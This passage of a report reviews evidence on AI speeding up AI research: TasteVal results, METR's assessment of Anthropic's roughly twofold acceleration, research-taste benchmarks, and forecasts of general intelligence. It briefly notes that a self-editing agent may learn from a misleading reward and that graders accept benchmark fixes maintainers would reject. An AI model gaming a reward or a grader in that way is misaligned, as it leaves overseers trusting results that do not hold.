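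There are other reasons for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human entries did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved the multipliers on four tasks, but that is too few to be sure of the effect. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed, whereas the best human researchers measured the effect of chance in their first experiment.

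In TasteVal, the models planned experiments on other networks and stayed the same themselves, so it does not test self-modification. However, one variant gives a recent example of a harness gain that can be converted into months of progress instead of compute. Jaffe and Sherburn changed Claude Opus 5.0's harness so that the model had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. But total costs rose by 53%, and the interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

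The results matter most as an input to growth models. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, progress becomes self-sustaining in this model if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% from reported speed-ups, but they leave out research taste. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier rises by about 16% per point. If better taste helps as much in real AI research as it does on TasteVal, and AI directs all of that research, progress would be self-sustaining over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider.

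This conclusion is fragile. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The conclusion also assumes that an ability measured on one chip grows just as fast in research on enormous clusters. Compute may therefore be less of a bottleneck than the simple model suggests, but nobody has yet measured this on clusters that large.

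### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

The best direct evidence of a speed-up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

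METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
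| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row could mean that Anthropic understated its earlier models' scores, which would make the later rise look too steep. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, this implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

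Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for the growth model. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they relied on redacted material, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic dictated the result. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

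Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if progress doubles from its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company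 that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose that training compute and better software each used to account for half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten by now, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

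METR's published findings do not separate the effect of changes that models made to their own harnesses from everything else that sped up the company's work. The findings are therefore good evidence for the broad kind of loop, in which AI helps people build better AI, but almost no evidence about systems that redesign themselves.

### Research that Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, who extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that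 year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26%, which seems doubtful, since companies would naturally automate the easiest work first.

Code output is another indicator. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code was worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. But coding agents may write longer programs than people would for the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

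Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the tenfold figure that the calculation above suggests. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey in May and found that the answers revealed little about risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty people generally have in judging such things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, but that Anthropic had not explained what the survey behind the reported figure asked or how long people spent on their answers.

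### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gave every model its research problem, but an AI running a research programme would also have to choose one. Current models are noticeably weaker at this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of task but struggled where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of their designs useful.

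Other tests of judgement have similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Outside computer science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

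Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect measure, because a proposal that nobody published might have been better. Still, these tests use different methods and their results support the same conclusion. An AI that plans experiments very efficiently could speed up research while people choose its direction, but a self-redesign loop without people would need the missing skill of choosing that direction.

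### Whether better AI research leads to general ability

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even a complete automation of AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument has five steps:

1. A system can't become good at most things without practising them.
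2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't replace the missing data. An isolated system can't tell whether success in its simulation matches success in the world, and some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people act.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

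Reed considers programming an exception because the code that people leave behind is the work itself, while for most other work the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Even in programming, benchmark scores can be misleading. Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

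This directly challenges premise 4, and the evidence from Anthropic doesn't resolve the challenge, because METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks. An AI company could double its pace on such tasks every year and still make slow progress on negotiation or management.

The first step may be too strong, though. Some skills of general-purpose models have carried over to robotics, and in ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the rules of unfamiliar games within 2,000 actions. This fits Reed's view that learning requires contact with the real task, because the agent still had to play the games, but it played them only fairly briefly. If systems could learn a new job that quickly, the fifth step would cause much less delay. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

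Reed's argument is also about a system sealed inside a data centre. AI companies, however, sell their models, and their customers' work is a source of new problems. The argument therefore supports a forecast of slower and more uneven progress, with timing that depends partly on how fast businesses adopt AI and share their data.

This creates a trade-off for self-redesign. An agent that edits its harness while working for a customer gets the real feedback that Reed considers essential, but it can't go far beyond its model's abilities, and it may learn the wrong lesson from a misleading reward. A company that redesigns and retrains models can extend those abilities much further, but it depends more on tests that stand in for the real world.

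### Timelines for general intelligence

Company leaders tend to expect the loop soon. According to Reed, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, regards faster AI research as perhaps the most significant use of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects the loop soon but is alarmed by it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he urged the industry in September to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has given at least even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. These leaders see evidence that outsiders can't, but their companies' value depends on rapid progress.

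Independent forecasts vary much more:

- **Within about a year.** Cotra shows that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence in less than a year. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation to full recursive self-improvement, while noting that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.
- **Around three years.** The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI, based on the growing length of the tasks that models can complete.
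- **Around 2030.** With parameters that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set in August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model has a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn found that their TasteVal result would move this to late 2028 and raise the probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. They call this an extrapolation, not a forecast.
- **Decades.** In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform people at every task. The survey is older than all the evidence of acceleration described here.

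The dates are for different milestones, and superintelligence is a higher bar than general intelligence. Recent surprises have mostly favoured the earlier dates. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Cotra's extrapolation depends on the acceleration continuing to grow, and one year of data from one company can't establish that. A date around 2030 seems easier to defend than either extreme, if we treat an error of several years either way as quite likely.

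The short forecasts depend on AI doing more of the research that leads to new models, and none of them requires an agent that rewrites its own harness. Weng expects harness improvements to contribute to that research by first making agents better researchers. If they don't, general intelligence could still arrive soon, with self-redesign in the narrow sense contributing very little.

### Results that would change a forecast

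The first four rows of the table cover the broad loop, in which AI helps build its successors. The last two cover systems that redesign themselves.

| What to watch | Latest result | Reason to expect more from the loop | Reason to expect less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | A pace well above 2 without faster growth in compute | A return towards the earlier rate |
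| Research effort gained per index point | About 9%, without research taste | More than 17% | Little change as models improve |
| Quality of final results on TasteVal | Doubles every 14.6 months | A shorter doubling time, or entries with new inventions | Faster work but no better results |
| Choice between safety proposals | 60% agreement with researchers | 77% or more | Better coding without better judgement |
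| Tasks that a frontier model solves at least once in 64 or more attempts | No test yet with an automatically improved harness | A better harness adds many new tasks | A better harness raises only the single-attempt score |
| Evolved improvers compared with the original | Better after one set of runs, in Hyperagents | A lead that grows over several generations | A lead that fades |

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a higher threshold than the one in the first row, a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines training compute with the gains from better software. Some participants seem to have understood the question differently than intended, so a forecast that uses such a threshold has to define it carefully.

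One way to test Reed's objection is to measure how well models do work that their developer has neither trained them for nor collected data on. If each new model did much better at such work while the company concentrated on AI research, that would be strong evidence that gains in AI research carry over to other work. If models improved only in fields where customers had already used them for some time, forecasters should pay less attention to the pace of progress inside AI companies and more to how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.
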